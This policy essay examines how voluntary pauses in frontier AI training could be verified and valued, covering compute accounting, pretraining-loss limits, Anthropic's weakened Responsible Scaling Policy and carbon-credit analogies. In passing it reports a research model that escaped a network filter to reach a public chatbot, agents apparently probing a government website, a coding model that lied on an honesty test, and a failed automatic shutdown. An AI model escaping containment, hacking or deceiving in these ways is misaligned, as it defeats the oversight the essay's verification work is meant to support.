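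The next halt followed an escape on 20 September. An internal research model was training on a task that should have used only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the halt, for its most capable models, to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). "With tool-use" could describe inference alone or all three activities. If it describes all three, pretraining could have continued, because a model doesn't use tools while learning to predict text.

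OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more adversarial testing before restarting. It would not resume training the model that had escaped, and instead planned a new run with better alignment. OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the conditions, and told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

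OpenAI resumed work on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The 11 days are counted from the escape, when OpenAI stopped only one run. The company announced the wider halt on 25 September, so most of the affected work may have stopped for as little as six days. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that by late October the company no longer gave frontier models internet access during training.

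TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert about the escape within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If OpenAI could take that long to stop a run it wanted to stop, a manager's order to pause is weak evidence that the work has ended. Records of when each job released its chips are much better evidence.

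Outsiders could confirm very little about either halt. They can sometimes see what a developer's agents do on the open internet, as when Transluce spotted agents, apparently from OpenAI, trying to break into a US Department of Education website, but training leaves no such trace. In August OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed, but it didn't name its embedded assessors until mid-November. One of METR's tasks at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that the run OpenAI held back in the summer, or one like it, has started or soon will.

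Both halts were probably real. Many employees would have noticed if work had continued, and OpenAI had little reason to invent a halt that drew attention to its own security failures. Anthropic's partial pauses that summer are even harder to check, because the company disclosed them only afterwards. It told Axios that the pauses had given it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its models train.

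### Why the chips are the main thing to watch

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and those chips are expensive, bulky and hungry for electricity. The other ingredients of AI progress, data and ideas, fit on a drive or in somebody's head. Most proposals for checking a pause therefore start with the chips, and with a simple sum:

operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

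Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Six weeks is 3,628,800 seconds, so the total is

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 3,628,800 ≈ 1.45 × 10^26

The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. The imaginary cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, so a developer using it could announce a six-week pause, secretly train a model of that size and have almost two weeks left.

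The simplest way to prove a pause would be to switch the chips off, but hardly any company would do that. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for six weeks would waste about $200 million. The developer will instead use them to serve customers, test safety measures or run whatever else the pause allows, so checking the pause means checking what the computing was used for.

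The accounting has to be fairly precise, because an audit that misses 5 per cent of a developer's computing could miss a frontier model. Suppose a larger developer has a million such chips, which perform 1.45 × 10^27 operations in six weeks. If its records account for all but 5 per cent, the missing part is about 7 × 10^25 operations, enough to train many of the Claude models McCandlish described. Over a year, the same 5 per cent comes to about 6 × 10^26.

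### From counting chips to checking their work

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to confirm that the declared work was what the developer said it was and that there was no undeclared work. The second task includes accounting for all the time on known chips and looking for undeclared data centres. Their report, which is about AI agreements between states, draws partly on 18 expert interviews.

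A verifier would begin with an inventory of chips, including rented ones, and compare it with purchase records and cloud bills. Power readings can then show how busy the chips were. If the developer says that a building served customers for 300 hours but its meters show 900 hours of heavy use, the developer has to explain the other 600. Power readings alone don't show what the chips were computing, so the verifier also needs data on the traffic between them. When chips pretrain a model together, they exchange data constantly, whereas serving customers usually involves smaller groups of chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of it also consists of the model writing answers.

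Workload records fill that gap if they are true. To check them, the verifier picks short segments at random, reruns the same code on the same data using trusted machines, and compares the results. The chance of detection is calculated as it is for random checks of erased memory. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, checking 300 would catch the developer 95 per cent of the time, but the chance falls to 26 per cent if only 0.1 per cent are false. Rounding differences between chips can also make an honest rerun come out slightly differently, so the comparison is not exact.

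The table sets out how ready these checks are, mostly following Baker and colleagues.

| Check | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How much computing the developer could have done | Purchase and rental records already exist | Misses chips that nobody declared |
| Power sensors | Whether the total work matches the declared work | Would work with existing chips, but somebody must make and install the sensors | Can't identify the work alone |
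| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Simpler versions would work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran | Some versions are already common | Requires trust in the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Rerunning samples | Whether workload records are true | Needs trusted clusters and more research | Covers only what the developer recorded |
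| Interviews and whistleblowers | Work missing from every record | Available now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the hardware checks until researchers make substantial progress on them. They outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the tools. Their scheme is also meant for projects that run for months, whereas OpenAI's halts lasted two weeks and 11 days at most.

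States have no agreement to pause AI that these tools could verify, and one doesn't look close. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. A voluntary pause by one company is easier to check in some respects. The company can open its scheduling system to an embedded evaluator, who can compare the logs with electricity and cloud bills without waiting for new chips. A company is also probably less able than a state to build a secret data centre. An unannounced inspection would also help, if the company agreed to it before the pause began.

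### Research that needs very few chips

Checks on computing work well for large training runs but poorly for research into new methods, much of which needs little computing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the methods used to build Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods came from work that needed fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent, or around 10^21 operations. At the speed assumed above, eight chips would do that many operations in less than four days, and the 100,000-chip cluster would do them in 25 seconds. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-chip cluster in the world.

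Large experiments still matter, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. A developer could collect promising methods during a pause on large runs, but it would not know which of them worked on large models. This somewhat limits how much small-scale research can undermine the pause, and it makes the last stage of research, large-scale testing, easier to detect than the first.

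Scher considers how governments could verify a ban on some AI research under an international halt, but does not specify which research the ban would cover. Scher works at MIRI, which has proposed such a halt. The paper lists 28 mechanisms. Eight deal with covert projects, 12 with organisations that have declared themselves likely to do relevant work, five with the use of declared chips, and three with stopping dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, such as having world leaders say loudly that secret AI projects are a serious offence.

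Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to detect covert projects, and suggests paying them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A voluntary pause carries no penalties, so the developer would have to fund the reward itself, perhaps by giving the money to an outside body before the pause starts. Scher also proposes international search warrants, since researchers tend to write their ideas down. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent because it allows short-notice inspections that no member state may refuse, although no state has ever requested one.

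The list for declared organisations is more useful for judging a company's own pledge. Resident auditors could work inside the company, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers could register their plans before each experiment. Five or more employees from different divisions could periodically sign a statement that no banned research is under way or planned. Getting all of them to sign a false statement would be harder than getting only the chief executive to sign one. An AI model could read the company's code and report only possible breaches, so that human inspectors never see trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the review took place and that the company's staff hadn't tricked the model.

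Evaluators could also look for unexplained capability gains. If a developer says it has stopped all research but its newest internal model in March scores much higher than its newest one in January, someone has probably found an improvement. This check detects progress from any source, but it requires access to unreleased models.

People are a fairly good target for monitoring at present because, by Scher's estimate, only tens of thousands have the skills to advance the frontier. A legal ban would also deter most of them. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. If AI agents take over most of the research, there will be less need to monitor employees' laptops or give them polygraph tests, two of the listed measures that would be deeply unpleasant. But agents are very easy to copy, and some can run on ordinary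 computers.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Baker and colleagues point out that proving compliance with a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule achieves its purpose. For example, a verifier might be able to check a cap of 10^26 operations on each training run, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have complied with it without any change.

On 22 November Pachocki suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens,

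loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each correct next token)

A lower loss is better. Researchers often report loss as perplexity, which is e^loss when they use natural logarithms. A loss of 0.9 then gives a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were choosing each token from 2.5 equally likely ones.

Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would adopt "common limits" that combine loss with other measurements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Because each developer would adopt the limits individually, the proposal may be legally safer than a joint agreement between competitors. According to TechSpot, an antitrust lawsuit has already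 followed Amodei and Altman's call for a slowdown.

Loss has advantages over a count of operations. An evaluator with the pretrained model and a secret set of test texts could measure it directly, and it reflects progress from better methods as well as from more chips. For that reason, a METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than computing alone. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

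OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its own models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The loss would have taken 15 months to reach a limit set 0.028 below its current level at the old rate, but would take a little over two months at the new one, so a limit that seems generous could soon start to restrict development.

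Kaplan first objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures below appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The last column is a general capability score that Anthropic calculates, where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
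| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than either, but scores only 10 points more than GPT-4o and 12 fewer than o3. A loss limit set just below 0.9 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

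Kaplan also objects that a developer can change its measured loss by rearranging training or reformatting the test. A developer near the limit would want a higher loss. It might leave some of its programming data out of pretraining and teach it later, so that the pretrained model looks worse at predicting code than the finished model is. Anthropic and OpenAI also measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss is falling but not the values themselves. Holding both companies to the same limit would require a common test that neither controls.

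Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. That is more complete, but each extra measure gives the developer another definition to argue about. Any measure has to cover unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts included three internal models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above Anthropic's best public model.

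### Effort that moves to whatever nobody counts

Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning is very close to displacement in carbon markets, where logging moves from a protected forest to the one next door. (Kaplan doesn't draw that comparison.) The same subtraction applies:

real reduction = announced reduction − effort that moved to uncounted work

Suppose a developer uses 50 per cent of its chips for pretraining, 20 for reinforcement learning, 10 for experiments and 20 for customers. It pauses pretraining, then moves 35 points of the freed capacity to reinforcement learning and experiments and 15 to customers. Its announced reduction is 50 points, but work on new capabilities has fallen only from 80 per cent of its chips to 65. If an hour of reinforcement learning adds more capability than an hour of pretraining did, the 15-point fall may still overstate the slowdown.

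If a paused developer ends its lease on rented chips, the cloud company will offer them to the next customer, which may be a rival that hasn't paused. The developer's records would show no violation, so an assessor should ask what happened to any capacity the developer gave up.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to cap the computing that companies use for "capabilities activities". They try to limit displacement within a company through how they define that term, and they judge a definition by three tests. Cutting the counted activities should slow AI progress substantially. It should still do so if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the cap. Experts should also be able to agree fairly easily on which activities count.

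The simplest definition that passes counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be free to spend computing on safety and to give outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. So they allow some exemptions, such as narrow safety work and narrow product development, but would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. If the exemptions prove too hard to police, they would accept dropping those two.

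It seems right to count every project toward the cap until the developer shows that it isn't capabilities research. Most relabelling succeeds because someone else has to prove that a project is capabilities research, and the developer knows far more about it. The drawback is that the cap will delay some useful safety research.

The proposal has a gap, though, because Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computing as negligible. This is sensible if the aim is to limit total computing, but half of the methods in the study that Scher cites needed only a handful of chips, and a capped company has good reason to put its best people on such research. A cap on computing would also need some of Scher's checks on people and plans.

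### What a pause stores up

When a pause ends, the developer may resume with better methods, more data and new chips acquired in the meantime. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that under a limit on pretraining, developers could use the wait to find better ways to train. Lorica adds that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, partly through work done by AI.

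A rough calculation shows how much of a pause a developer can win back. If the efficiency of training grows sixfold a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, then over six weeks it grows by a factor of

6^(42/365) ≈ 1.23

A run that would have taken 90 days now takes 73, so the developer recovers 17 of the 42 days. If its stock of chips also doubles every year, the combined speedup is about 1.33, the run takes 68 days, and the developer recovers 22 days, more than half of the pause. These figures assume that research continues at full speed during the pause. It probably wouldn't, because researchers who can't run large experiments will spend some of their time after the restart on ideas that fail at scale.

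The developer could also keep the 90-day schedule and train a stronger model, which becomes more worrying as pauses get longer. After a year-long pause, a sixfold gain in efficiency and twice as many chips would give the first new run 12 times the effective compute of the last run before the pause. Nobody would have tested safety measures on the models that would normally have come in between. A long pause with no limits on the restart might therefore be worse in one respect than a steady slowdown, because it replaces several small increases in capability with one large one.

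A pause commitment can deal with this by also covering the restart. For example, the developer could promise that its first training run after the pause will use no more than twice the effective compute of its last run before it, and that it will wait for an outside evaluation before going further. Pachocki's limits would have a similar effect, because having saved up chips wouldn't entitle a developer to cross the next limit. They would work better if they also covered reinforcement learning.

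Safety work done during a pause may last longer than the delay itself. OpenAI used its summer halt to extend its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 per cent to the computing used for the monitored work. If that monitoring is still running a year later, the pause has had a lasting effect, even if OpenAI's models are as capable as they would have been without the pause. Before a pause begins, the developer should list the safeguards it plans to build, so that an evaluator can test them when work resumes and again some months later.

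Checking whether the delay lasted is harder. On the first day of a pause, the developer could give an evaluator a forecast of its models' monthly capability scores for the next year. If the scores match the forecast again a year later, the delay was temporary. But a forecast made in January 2026 from OpenAI's loss data would have missed a sevenfold acceleration that began within weeks, and no evaluator could have told from the scores alone how much faster OpenAI would have progressed without its halts.

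## Planning for commitments that are reversed

A developer can keep to a pause for three months and withdraw the commitment in the fourth. Carbon programmes plan for reversals such as forest fires by setting aside credits to cover the losses. AI developers rarely state what should happen if they go back on a commitment, although several have already gone back on one.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

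Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. If a model gained a dangerous skill, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, it would need stricter safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to the summary of the original version in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with a much weaker one. The table compares the new policy with the version in use since May 2025, in which ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections against misuse and theft.

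| Subject | From May 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model before its safeguards are ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, which depend on its competitors |
| Offering or storing such a model | As a last resort, Anthropic withdraws the model or deletes its weights | Anthropic reports whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks |
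| Changing the policy | Anthropic publishes the change before it takes effect | Anthropic publishes the change by the day it takes effect |

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". Both of the remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is well protected, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. The policy requires no delay when a rival is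 close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown, which is probably the most common case.

Anthropic (2026) explained that the old thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Governments had been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

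Whether Anthropic broke a commitment depends on what it had committed to. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise it. He also accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Anthropic seems to have followed its rules for changing the policy, but those rules gave very little protection against a reversal.

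In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it delayed its next pretraining run. So it gave up the promise but later did some of what the promise was for. By 8 July it had revised the new policy four times, according to the version list on its website, so an assessor who read the policy in March would already be out of date.

### Pledges that weakened elsewhere

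In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited their competitors as a reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for action on AI risk and that its panel includes several researchers who share its concerns. That is a good reason to be cautious about the grades it gives companies, but it matters less for this finding because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

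The Index also describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind came to support a pause in principle. They would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have since halted or delayed some training without waiting for others, so in the second half of 2026 they went further than their written promises.

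A company can also abandon a pledge without editing it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog, has tracked. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model rated "High" for hacking skill, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

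### When a pledge ought to change

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping their pledges flexible. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. An unchangeable policy would have kept the worse rule. But Anthropic had also just missed the three-month deadline by three days, which shows that a sensible correction can also be convenient for the company making it.

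Gallagher quotes a stronger argument from Karnofsky, that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to this pressure. Still, a strict pledge can make the tests it depends on less reliable, because the people who run them know the consequences of a bad result.

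The argument about rivals is also partly right, because the public loses little when a hold ends if a competitor already sells the same capability. Anthropic goes further and argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

A company can call almost any inconvenience new evidence. As Gallagher notes, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard these policies once the policies became inconvenient. A fair compromise is to write the conditions for ending a pledge in advance and let somebody else decide whether they have been met. For example, a developer could promise to withhold a model for a year, or until an outside evaluator finds a public model that matches its hacking score. By contrast, only the developer can apply a condition such as "Until we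 no longer believe we have a significant lead."

### What a temporary commitment is worth

If any pledge may end early, an assessor needs a way to value temporary ones. In *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits*, Balmford, Keshav and colleagues (2023) developed a method for forests. They assume that all forest credits are probably impermanent, and treat permanence as additionality over time. In each period, they compare the carbon a project loses with the carbon lost by similar land outside it.

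Suppose a forest project and a comparison area start with the same amount of carbon. In the first decade, the comparison area loses half its carbon and the project loses none, so the project earns credits. In the second decade, both lose the same amount, so the project's advantage doesn't change. In the third, the comparison area has no trees left and the project loses the rest of its own. Only this last loss counts as a reversal, because it eliminates the project's advantage over the comparison area.

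Balmford and colleagues then subtract the damage from the later release:

equivalent permanence = (value of a permanent tonne − present cost of the later release) / value of a permanent tonne

The cost of the later release is always smaller than the value of the original saving, because they discount future harm faster than the damage from each tonne grows. Suppose a forest stores a tonne for 30 years and then releases all of it. If the damage from a tonne grows by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the release costs (1.02/1.03)^30, or about 75 per cent of the original value. Equivalent permanence is then 0.25, and a buyer needs four such credits to match one permanent tonne. (The growth rate and the 30 years are invented.)

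For three hypothetical projects, Balmford and colleagues calculated values between 0.26 and 0.39, so a buyer would need roughly 2.6 to 3.8 credits to match the benefit of one permanent tonne. This would cost between $80 and $160, compared with a reported average of $140 for carbon stored underground. The result depends heavily on the discount rate, and forest credits look much more expensive at rates below 2 per cent. Some climate researchers object that storage does nothing to meet a temperature target if it ends before the target's deadline. Balmford and colleagues reply with an analogy to health policy, arguing that a policy aimed at people born after 2050 would be a poor reason to ignore an extra year of life for people alive now.

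They don't discuss AI, but their central idea carries over well. A hold on a model is worth something in each month in which the public would otherwise have had the capability and, because of the hold, doesn't. Suppose a developer promises to hold a model for 12 months, and at the end of each month there is a 5 per cent chance that it gives up. If p is that chance and T is the number of months that count, then

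expected duration = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(T−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^T) / p

For p = 0.05 and T = 12, this gives about 9.2 months. If rivals match the capability after seven months, later months add nothing, so T is 7 and the expected duration falls to about 6.0 months. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the monthly chance of reversal. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, which would suggest about 3.4 per cent a month, but one broken promise is a very small sample.

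The same calculation can include the baseline. If the developer would have spent the first two months on testing anyway, those months aren't additional, and about 4.1 remain. The announced 12 months would then overstate the additional time almost threefold, even if no one lied.

The average length of a hold can still be misleading. If defenders need five months to fix the flaws a model could exploit, a four-month hold may be of little use to them. The 81 per cent chance that the hold in the example lasts at least five months is therefore more useful to them than the average. The risk of reversal probably isn't constant either. It is likely to rise as a rival gets close, because that is when waiting has the biggest drawbacks and seems to achieve the least.

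Balmford and colleagues deal with uncertainty by starting with a deliberately pessimistic forecast and issuing more credits later if the forest does better. An assessor of an AI hold could do the same, crediting the developer with six months at first and adding more if the hold is still in place and unmatched in month eight, which would give the developer a reason to continue. But the method needs an end date, and Anthropic's November hold on general releases, which Eadicicco reported, has none.

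### Carbon's remedies applied to AI

Carbon programmes have tried several ways to handle reversals. The AI versions below extend those ideas and do not come from the carbon literature.

A buffer pool would require a developer to claim less restraint than it promised. For example, it might promise 12 months, claim nine and keep three in reserve. This is sensible, but a pool shared between companies would probably run short, as California's did, because a fast-moving rival puts pressure on every other developer at once. The four companies that weakened their pause pledges were all competing with one another.

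Owners who deliberately cut down credited trees commonly have to replace the credits. Similarly, an AI developer that ended a six-week pause after four weeks could be required to delay its next training run by two weeks. This would work fairly well if the aim were to slow development overall, since a later delay also does that, but badly if staff were supposed to secure the weights during the missed weeks.

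Insurance is a poor match for most AI reversals. The 12-month hold in the example has a 43 per cent chance of ending early, so an insurer would need a premium of at least $43 million for $100 million of cover. The developer, as the insurer's customer, could also trigger a payout by choosing to end the hold. Insurance makes more sense for theft, which the developer doesn't choose.

A bond suits deliberate reversals better. The developer would deposit money with an outside body and lose it by releasing the model early. If an early release would earn an extra $200 million a month and six months remained, the bond would have to exceed $1.2 billion to outweigh the extra earnings. The outside body could spend a forfeited bond on fixing the flaws that the model is good at finding.

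Monitoring is easier to sustain for AI than for forests, because a withheld capability may be common within a year, while a carbon programme may have to monitor the same trees for a century. The developer should pay for the whole period in advance, so that it can't end the monitoring by cancelling the evaluator's contract.

Temporary credits are probably the best model for AI holds. The Clean Development Mechanism issued credits for tree planting that expired after a set time, and buyers then had to replace them. Demand was low, largely because buyers needed permanent offsets. Nobody needs an AI hold as a permanent offset, so a developer loses little by claiming credit only for the months of the hold that have already passed.

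### Why other restraint can't make up for a release

One lost tonne of carbon can be replaced by another because carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, and the climate responds to the total. The public's access to a dangerous skill works differently:

climate effect depends on the sum of all emissions

available capability = the highest score among models that people can use

If people can download a model that scores 80 on a hacking test, holding back ten models that score 70 leaves the available capability at 80, because it depends on the best released model rather than the sum across models. Holding back a better coding model would not help either if the released model's dangerous skill were designing pathogens.

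The contrast is less sharp for models that stay on the developer's servers. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Switching off a hosted model stops further use, but the developer can't take back knowledge of the flaws customers have already found or the models they have distilled. Published weights are different, because thousands of people may have copied them before the developer changes its mind. Carbon replacement is also imperfect, because a tonne replaced ten years late has warmed the planet for ten years.

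For open weights, planning for a reversal has to happen before the release. A developer that wants to end a hold could first offer the model to selected defenders, then host it for everyone with safeguards, and publish the weights last, if at all, because only that step is impossible to undo. Each step should last long enough for an evaluator to look for serious misuse.

### What makes a pledge harder to drop

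Several mechanisms can raise the cost of going back on a pledge, but each one leaves a way out.

| Mechanism | What it adds | How a developer could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Time for others to object and prepare | Wait for the period to end |
| Outside consent | Somebody else can refuse | Choose an agreeable outsider |
| Contract | The other party can sue | Persuade or pay the other party to release it |
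| Securities disclosure | Investors can sue over misleading statements | Announce the change honestly |
| California's SB 53 | The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework | Rewrite the framework |
| Federal law | Could cover every American developer at once | Lobby Congress, which has yet to pass one |

Companies can easily give notice before reversing a commitment, but current practice is poor. Anthropic announced its February policy on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no time to object. Thirty days would be enough for a public debate. If defenders need 150 days to patch their systems, the notice should be that long, though few companies would accept it.

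Under the February policy, Anthropic's board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body set up to look after the company's mission. The Trust can't block a change by disagreeing. In April, Anthropic did give the Trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, so it is evidently willing to share some authority. Extending that power to any change that weakens a pledge would take only a modest formal step and would probably make a large practical difference.

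A contract needs a counterparty that wants to enforce it. A customer waiting for the new model would release the developer from a promise to withhold it, but a safety charity that held the bond would not. A technical arrangement can be stronger still, because if an evaluator has destroyed its half of an encryption key, the developer's board cannot restore it by a vote.

Stock market rules punish a company for misleading investors, but they don't stop it from changing its plans. They also encourage companies to warn about risks instead of making promises. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors to expect "significant and unpredictable legal claims" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

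SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Because only these vaguer promises were legally binding, Anthropic could drop its voluntary pause commitment without breaking the law. A developer may also amend its compliance framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

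SB 53's penalties are also small, capped at $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, defends the law's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good standards. That is a fair argument against writing technical details into law, but a weaker one against requiring a developer to keep a promise until a stated date.

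Federal law could close some of these gaps, but Congress is at an impasse and President Trump opposes new rules. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal duty to publish a safety framework or have outsiders check it. Such an override could remove what little force SB 53 has.

### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It is one page long and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's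 *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI isn't legally binding. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. None of the commitment's four points requires a company to delete, withhold or pause anything, although the auditors might one day check promises to do so.

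The agreement has since become easier to check, because on 3 December the companies and Trump's AI task force set deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Nobody can make a company meet these deadlines, but from 1 January anyone can ask each of the six to name its auditor.
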